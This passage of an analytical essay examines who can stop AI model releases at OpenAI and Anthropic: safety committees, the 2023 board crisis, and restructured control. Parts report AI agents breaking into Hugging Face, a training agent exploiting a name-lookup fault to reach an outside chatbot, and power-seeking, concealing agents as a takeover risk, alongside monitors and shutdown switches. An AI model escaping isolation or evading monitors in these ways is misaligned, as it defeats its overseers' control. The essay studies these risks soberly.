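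OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and brought it up. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test in the meeting.

Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that winter that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, so this account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. But the approvals are a matter of record, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing them.

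The next dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, but she was testifying under oath about her own conversation with Altman.

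Molo also put his version to Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, who said that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Schizer was assuming Molo's facts, not confirming them, and the jury never reached the question.

The DSB does not seem to have refused anything in these cases. People released or tested a model without going through it, or allegedly misreported what it had approved. A stricter veto would not have helped, but a technical lock might have, by preventing engineers from putting a model on public servers without a recorded approval.

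OpenAI held the review for GPT-4o but rushed it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that safety staff had squeezed their tests into about a week before the May launch, and that OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

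A week may be long enough to run automated tests on a model that resembles its predecessor, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result. Once a company has announced a launch party, a tester who wants another week has to ask for it in front of everyone. The episode was an early trial of the five-month-old Preparedness Framework, and it suggests that whoever sets the launch date has a good deal of power over the review.

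### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in late May 2024, two weeks after the GPT-4o launch and soon after the company closed its Superalignment team. Morris reported that the committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman, who was therefore helping to review procedures he ran, and three other directors: board chair Bret Taylor, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

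*OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters) reports that the committee used those 90 days to recommend that it become an independent body. Altman and Taylor left it in September 2024. Zico Kolter became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined D'Angelo and Seligman. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) lists all the members. The committee could now supervise safety tests and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. This partly matched Altman's 2015 suggestion about the lab's leader, but only for one committee, since he kept his seat on the main board.

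The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, reported the same number. Kolter added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

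Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC is more than decorative, because he was under oath and had first-hand knowledge. He also mentioned a final review, which suggests that the committee examines important models before release, without waiting for a complaint. But he did not name the two models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, and the campaign could not find out when or why the committee had acted. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Two short postponements would not show what happens when the committee wants to stop an important product for six months.

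The committee may also lack the time and staff to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. A director who also runs a university department or a company cannot rerun a test to check a manager's briefing. A few full-time analysts reporting to Kolter would probably help the committee more than another formal power would.

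### Christiano's reasons for joining

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

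His argument starts from the chance that AI will soon do AI research by itself. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Recursive self-improvement could follow. If it were strong enough, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

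Christiano also worried about how labs train their agents. They reward an agent for succeeding, which could teach it to seek power and hide its actions whenever that earns more reward. He thought recent incidents showed that this was no longer only theoretical. If a lab built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected that people would permanently lose control of it and that most people could die.

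He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expected the risk to grow. He said his estimates were his beliefs, not the output of a model. His one-year figure for the industry was forty times the 0.1% that Altman called unacceptable at the UN Security Council two weeks later.

Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the SSC, which does most of its work in private. His appointment makes the committee more likely to notice a gap in the tests. But he has only one vote, and outsiders may never learn how he used it.

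### Two Astra models

GPT-6 Astra was the hardest known test of the procedure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and imposed its strictest security rules on all work with the model. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold until they complied. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work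 out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days of the announcement.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, because the company had intended to add them before any model reached that level. The campaign Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising the protections for Astra "at the moment of need". It also read the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model once it was Critical.

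Writing a standard in advance keeps the people who want to release a model from choosing a standard they know it can meet. OpenAI had less than four weeks between its first warning and the Critical designation, and during that time it was assessing the model, inventing the safeguards and preparing the launch. However, it is hard to design protections against an ability nobody has seen, and the company did slow down and publish its reasons.

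The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The committee presumably agreed to Astra's release, or at least did not object. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's handling of safety.

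Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is the clearest public case of OpenAI holding back a named model for safety. It cannot be one of the two delays Kolter described, since he testified four months earlier.

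OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own. That could mean that the SAG advised against release and Altman agreed, that Altman acted first, or that the SSC insisted. The difference matters because an executive who holds back a model this month can release a similar one next month under more pressure, whereas a refusal from the SSC would show that it can stop a release executives want. Withholding 6.1 was also easier than withholding the original Astra would have been, because customers already had a recent model to use.

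### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model after reading a report on its abilities and another on its safeguards. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. The directors could object, but the policy did not require their consent.

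Anthropic's safety officer has a stronger position than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members can only recommend. But Kaplan, who is the current officer, and Amodei both have large stakes in Anthropic. The company has since rewritten the policy, and its leaders decided to delay a model in November 2026.

Google DeepMind gives more formal power to committees. Under Google's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The councils described earlier can make this judgment. The framework formally requires approval rather than advice, but executives sit on the councils and Google chooses which body is appropriate.

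METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. The policies differ more in who applies those conditions. Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI has a board committee with a publicly stated power to stop a particular release, which is a real advantage. At all three labs, executives ordinarily make the decision, and directors have to intervene to change it.

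### The gap before release

By the time a lab checks a model at launch, it has already trained the model, tested it with real tools and perhaps used it inside the company. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Even a very strict release committee would not have reviewed that model.

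Testing is risky too, because one way to find out whether a model can break into a network is to let it try. Internal use can then reveal faults that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model the company had trained to work for long periods. After a small group of staff began using it, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure, paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The public was better off because employees encountered the problem first, but OpenAI's own systems were exposed in the meantime.

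The Preparedness Framework covers internal use and, for Critical models, development. But a lab has to test a model before it knows that the model is Critical, so the strictest rules may take effect after some of the danger has already arisen. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain reads it as mostly covering models released to the public, so much of what OpenAI promises about earlier stages is voluntary.

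On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave the company's fullest account of those stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Public use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigations |

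A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI isolates research models because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. These models have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them at a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on one famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody can read everything 10,000 agents do, so the company also monitors all use of its most advanced models at this stage.

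The move from research to internal deployment may be the most important of these decisions. A model in internal use can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and the systems the company runs on. OpenAI described this move as a large change in risk. Before making it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. The SAG may examine the decision and the SSC oversees it, 日本時事新聞 reported. If the SAG's review is optional, it is a weak safeguard for a step that puts a new model in contact with its successors' code. Managers who want to use the model could have too much influence over the decisions the SAG does not review.

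Google went further in its written policy in 2025, when it extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that structured safety documents should be required to continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, and OpenAI was still working on rules to put the idea into practice.

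A board committee cannot approve every experiment, because a lab runs far too many and a runaway agent can do damage before a director hears about it. So the power to stop a model during research has to belong to staff on duty and to automatic systems. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. It has also built a central switch, called Control Room, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models also stop.

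The speed of the switch may not be the main problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise used a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts a month earlier, so either staff did not class this alert as serious or they missed the deadline by about two hours. If they spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, a 35-second switch would have helped very little.

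OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers. This was a substantial response to an agent that had only asked a chatbot some questions, and it reflects well on the company. Before the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, staff had linked suspicious activity to the running test and advised that stopping it "was not required".

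The decision to restart a model deserves as much attention as the decision to stop it. It makes sense to let staff on duty stop a model with little evidence, since they may have to act at three in the morning. A restart is rarely so urgent, and the pressure to resume comes from the managers whose work is on hold. OpenAI could require the SSC's consent before resuming a major run that it stopped for safety reasons. These decisions should be rare enough for part-time directors to handle, and the committee would receive them while the model was still in the lab.

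## Whether the board can overrule the executives

A committee's refusal to restart a model has little effect if the executives can get it reversed a week later. Directors who want to overrule a chief executive need accurate information about the company, the legal right to act on it, and enough support from staff and backers for the decision to last.

OpenAI's board tested its power to overrule executives when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors had a strong legal right to dismiss him but poor information, and they had so little support that he regained his job within five days.

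### The directors who dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members at the start of 2023. By the end of July three had left: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, which left three insiders who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the board's chair) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley).

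The three outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority on the six-member board, and Sutskever provided it. On the old nine-member board, the other five members could have outvoted those four, so the vacancies mattered about as much as the evidence against Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. If OpenAI had followed Altman's 2015 suggestion to keep the lab's leader off the board, the three outsiders would have had a majority on a five-member board without Sutskever.

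Nobody outside OpenAI's board had a vote on the matter, and few boards have been as free to act on their own. OpenAI's first bylaws let only the directors elect or remove directors, and Microsoft had no seat even though it had committed about $13 billion.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. It also removed Brockman as chair. He was to stay on as president but quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Mira Murati became interim chief executive, and the board praised her as the leader of OpenAI's research, product and safety work.

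The statement's complaint was serious for directors who relied on Altman for most of their information. But the statement gave no example of what he had concealed, so a reader who trusted him had no way to check the complaint.

### What Toner, Sutskever and Murati said later

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright to the board. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies under OpenAI's name. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The false claim about Deployment Safety Board approvals, described earlier, would be one example.

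Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. He was angry about a 2023 paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to releasing models unfavourably with Anthropic's.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced, although the directors had described it as a "deliberative review process".

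Murati told staff in March 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman. She said that individual directors had come to her, that Altman already knew everything she told them, and that she was not responsible for what the old board did. At the 2026 trial, she testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors also testified that he had misled them.

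These accounts agree on the main point, and two of the witnesses gave theirs under oath. The accounts are less independent than they look, since the outside directors relied on Sutskever's memo and the memo relied heavily on Murati. Still, Toner and her colleagues had seen some of the problems themselves, including the ChatGPT launch and the missing approvals. The board probably had good grounds for distrusting Altman, but it had done much less to make sure it could prove them to anyone else.

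### How the decision came apart

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Four directors dismissed Altman, and Murati became interim chief executive |
| Saturday 18 | Executives demanded an explanation, while investors pressed for Altman's return |
| Sunday 19 | Talks with Altman failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch |
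| Monday 20 | Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 | The board agreed to take Altman back and to replace most of its own members |

The staff had the most direct power over the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He also wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The outside directors had lost their fourth vote and the source of much of their evidence.

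Employees had a financial reason to sign even if they had no strong view of Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and some employees expected to become rich within weeks. Without Altman, and perhaps most of its researchers, the company would have been worth far less, and the sale would probably have collapsed.

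Employees who quit in protest would ordinarily have lost their salaries as well as the sale. Microsoft removed much of that risk by offering a job at matching pay to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the people, the computers and the data to carry on.

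By some later accounts, few employees wanted to work for Microsoft, so their threat to move there may have been partly a bluff. The directors could not safely assume that it was. If they were wrong, OpenAI's researchers would have continued the same work inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. Sutskever testified that when someone warned that OpenAI might be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Legally, she had a point, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But if the researchers had moved to Microsoft, the board would have had no one to carry out its mission.

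The board made its position worse by not explaining its decision. According to Hagey's biography, executives pressed the directors for evidence, but the directors felt unable to give it because it would have exposed Murati as a source. They had told almost nobody in advance because they feared that Altman would organise against them if he found out. That fear was reasonable, given what happened over the next four days, but the secrecy left them with no successor committed to the decision, no explanation ready for staff and no understanding with Microsoft.

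Altman returned, at first without a board seat, and agreed to an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

### The law firm's review and Altman's side

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. Its lawyers interviewed former directors, executives and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions in March 2024.

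WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in removing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board and three new directors joined it on the day OpenAI released a summary of the findings.

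This is useful evidence because WilmerHale could see documents that outsiders could not. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying findings. The two directors in charge also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, so it would have been awkward for them to conclude that he should go. People still dispute exactly what happened (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

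Altman has conceded some of the criticism. After the review he apologised for how he had dealt with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". In January 2025 he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people", including himself. His defenders can point to the staff, most of whom wanted him back. Their support is some evidence in his favour, because many of them had seen much more of his work than Toner had. It is weaker evidence of whether he was honest with the directors, which most employees could not have known.

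When Toner went public, Taylor replied that the review had already concluded that safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. The 2026 trial did not settle the matter either.

### How much of it was about safety

Emmett Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. This agrees with the law firm's account, and neither Toner nor Sutskever has described the dismissal as an attempt to stop a particular model. Their complaints were mostly about whether they could believe Altman, including on some safety matters.

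| Complaint | Connection with safety |
|---|---|
| Altman misreported which GPT-4 features had passed review | Direct |
| Altman and Brockman did not mention the unreviewed test in India | Direct |
| The board was not told about ChatGPT before its launch | Some, though the underlying model was already available to developers |
| Altman tried to remove Toner over her paper | Indirect, since the paper discussed safety |
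| Altman did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | None |
| Altman set executives against each other | None |

OpenAI and Toner can therefore both be right. The directors could conclude that they would not find out if a later model was dangerous, even if they did not think GPT-4 was. A board that depends on one person for its information has a safety problem if it distrusts that person, even when it is not worried about any particular model.

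Some boards may still be able to block a profitable model, despite what happened in November 2023. Dismissing a popular chief executive without explanation is one of the hardest things a board can attempt. Delaying a release by a month threatens far fewer people's jobs and shares, and the Safety and Security Committee has since done so twice without any reported resistance. The more worrying case lies between these two, where directors hold back a very valuable model for a long time and the executives fight the decision.

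### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first responded to its governance trouble with a 2024 plan that would have weakened the board by ending the nonprofit's control over the business. Not For Private Gain pointed out that, under this plan, the company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began to review the plan in October 2024. Its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She and her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in charge. A year after the review began, they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement with the California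 Attorney General.

The OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N. It owned roughly a quarter of the company after the restructuring, but its control does not depend on the size of that stake. The main terms are as follows:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Only the Foundation appoints them, and it can remove them | The Foundation may choose to give up its Class N shares |
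| Safety decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions this covers |
| Committee approval | A contract gives the Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve safety actions | The contract is not public |
| Zico Kolter | As committee chair, he stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings | He has no vote there |
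| Major changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to them | Notice is not a veto |

OpenAI Group's rule on safety decisions is unusually strong. A director who released a dangerous model because of the profit would break the company's charter, whereas a director of an ordinary company would have to worry about justifying to shareholders the profit lost by holding back a lucrative model. Such a breach would be hard to prove because directors rarely write down that they acted for profit. They can also say, often sincerely, that a release serves the mission by spreading the benefits of AI.

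Kolter's position deals with part of the information problem from 2023. He must get everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. Altman could no longer tell the company's board about a dangerous test without Kolter finding out, but he could still keep it from both of them. Access to managers' papers also won't help if the managers themselves do not understand what has happened. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether Kolter's committee had heard about earlier failures to keep agents isolated.

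The Foundation could do more about this than it seems to have done. OpenAI Group has to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. Kolter's committee could therefore have a group of full-time analysts, paid for by OpenAI Group, if the Foundation's directors asked for one. But Taylor, the chair, is unlikely to ask for many, given how he described the Foundation at the Musk trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

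### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, took seats on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

Overlap between the two boards has one advantage, which is that the Foundation's directors hear about the business firsthand. But it makes the Foundation's main power hard to use. If the company's board released a model against the mission, the Foundation would be expected to replace the people responsible, who would hold almost all the votes at the Foundation. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training, given partly by the company's own chief compliance officer, to remind them that their duty is to the mission.

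OpenAI also promised that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter would not sit on the company's board. Christiano, who joined in September, meets that condition as long as he does not join the company's board. Two directors cannot outvote the rest, but they can raise objections that colleagues who sit on both boards might avoid, and they can ask for a recorded vote.

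The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict of interest. Its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, pays for grants on curing diseases and helping workers adapt to AI. A director who blocks a major model may reduce the money available for these grants. The rule against considering shareholders' interests should apply here too, since the Foundation is a shareholder, but a director may find it harder to ignore a loss to charity than a loss to other investors.

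Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony about two delayed models is some evidence against his view. The board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 is also, in a way, evidence against it.

### Who could remove Kolter

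Suppose Kolter's committee refuses to release a model worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and the executives want him gone. The likely route is a vote of the Foundation's other directors, because Altman cannot dismiss him and the Foundation has no shareholders to vote him out. The original bylaws allowed such a vote, and neither attorney general obtained a term that rules it out.

The other directors could replace Kolter as the committee's chair by majority vote, without expelling him. The agreements name him only as the first chair, though they require any chair to sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and Delaware's before it makes significant changes in governance. Replacing the chair might not count as either kind of change, although either attorney general would probably notice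 and ask why.

A member of the company's board is more exposed to removal. The Foundation can remove directors, but both states' terms apply the word "sole" only to its power to appoint them, so shareholders may also have some power to remove them. If so, shareholders could remove a director for blocking a model, but the Foundation would choose the replacement, who might be no more willing to approve it.

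Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the current directors are not much more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He thought they were unlikely to do anything drastic soon, partly because Altman had chosen them. That slightly overstates Altman's role, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and kept his seat in the settlement. But Fried is right that a structure meant to last for decades has to work even when directors do not get along with the chief executive.

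He also expects pressure to change the terms when OpenAI sells shares to the public. If investors would pay much less because of the Foundation's powers, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the terms. The California agreement can end if both sides consent in writing, so a future attorney general could agree to end it.

The practical weakness of 2023 remains, because employees of a company that may list at up to $1 trillion could lose far more from a blocked model than they stood to lose then. But the committee's decisions have a better chance of lasting, because staff now know that it reviews models and can refuse them. A refusal through a familiar procedure, with written reasons, would be much easier to defend than an unexplained dismissal.

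### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, set up their company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped draft the trust, traces the idea to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful.

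The trustees hold one special share, called Class T, which lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) recorded that one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026. The other three belonged to Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. The remaining directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break a three-to-three tie, so Dario Amodei's side would have won any vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three. The Trust could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

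Vacancies at OpenAI in 2023 helped the directors who wanted to remove the chief executive, whereas at Anthropic they would have helped its chief executive stay.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Trust does not manage the company or set its strategy. Unlike Kolter's committee, the Trust cannot stop a particular release. If trustees think a model is too dangerous, they can advise the board and, if it ignores them, replace their directors. Replacing directors is a powerful threat, but it is a slow way to stop a launch that is days away.

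The trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. They are well qualified to question executives, but none is mainly known for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Christiano was one of its first trustees until 2024, so Anthropic once had safety expertise at this level of the kind OpenAI has now acquired.

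### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, disclosed a second source of control over the company. A company belonging to the seven founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share has no financial value, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

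| Holder | Power | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No expiry date, but amendment is possible |
| The founders' company | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors | Fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Nothing, but they cannot win alone |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share of the vote follows the public vote unless a majority of them agree. Four of the seven founders can therefore control that share. The number needed falls as founders leave, and once three remain, two would be enough.

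Each founder also owned about 240 million ordinary shares, or a little under 1.5% of the company, judging from other figures in the filing. Together they had about 10% of the company's value and just over half of the general votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut their combined stake to about 2% without reducing their votes. The pledge should weaken their financial reason to release a questionable model, but it would not weaken pride in the company or the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead to be useful.

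Founders' control could protect safety from outside investors. Public shareholders angry about a six-week delay could not vote out the Amodeis, and would have known this when they bought their shares. But founders' control does not protect safety from the founders. The seven founders, who include Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, choose three members of the board that should check their decisions.

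### Who could remove an Anthropic director

The founders could replace any of the three directors they elect, but only the Trust can remove the other four without cause. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that when the trustees choose or remove one of these four, the "designated" director, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change. If it does, Anthropic's employees, excluding the founders, decide by vote.

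The designated director may decide close votes, because the Trust can be sure of three of the seven seats and the founders of three. If the trustees tried to replace that director with someone stricter, the committee and the employees could keep the old one. Mowshowitz read the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

The employee vote could favour caution, because many people joined Anthropic out of worry about AI and may know more about a model than any trustee. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023, employees who were expecting a share sale sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive. A director who had just blocked Anthropic's best product therefore could not rely on employees' votes.

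Trustees are also vulnerable, because they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A trustee who backs an unpopular director must soon seek re-election from the other trustees, although those trustees own no shares in the company. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, is given an eight-year term.

Shareholders might be able to abolish the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If the mechanism survived the listing and counts the founders' special share, the founders and other shareholders could reach the threshold only by voting together. The founders could then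 block investors from abolishing the Trust or help them do it.

Directors at either company face little risk from a lawsuit over lost profits. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint by shareholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the law protects directors who balance the required interests, as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. The court also held that they have no duty to get the highest price when the company is sold. A well-documented decision to block a dangerous model should easily qualify for this protection. Directors who make that decision can still be removed from the board, because the law only protects them from paying damages.

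### Whether investors should be able to remove the guardians

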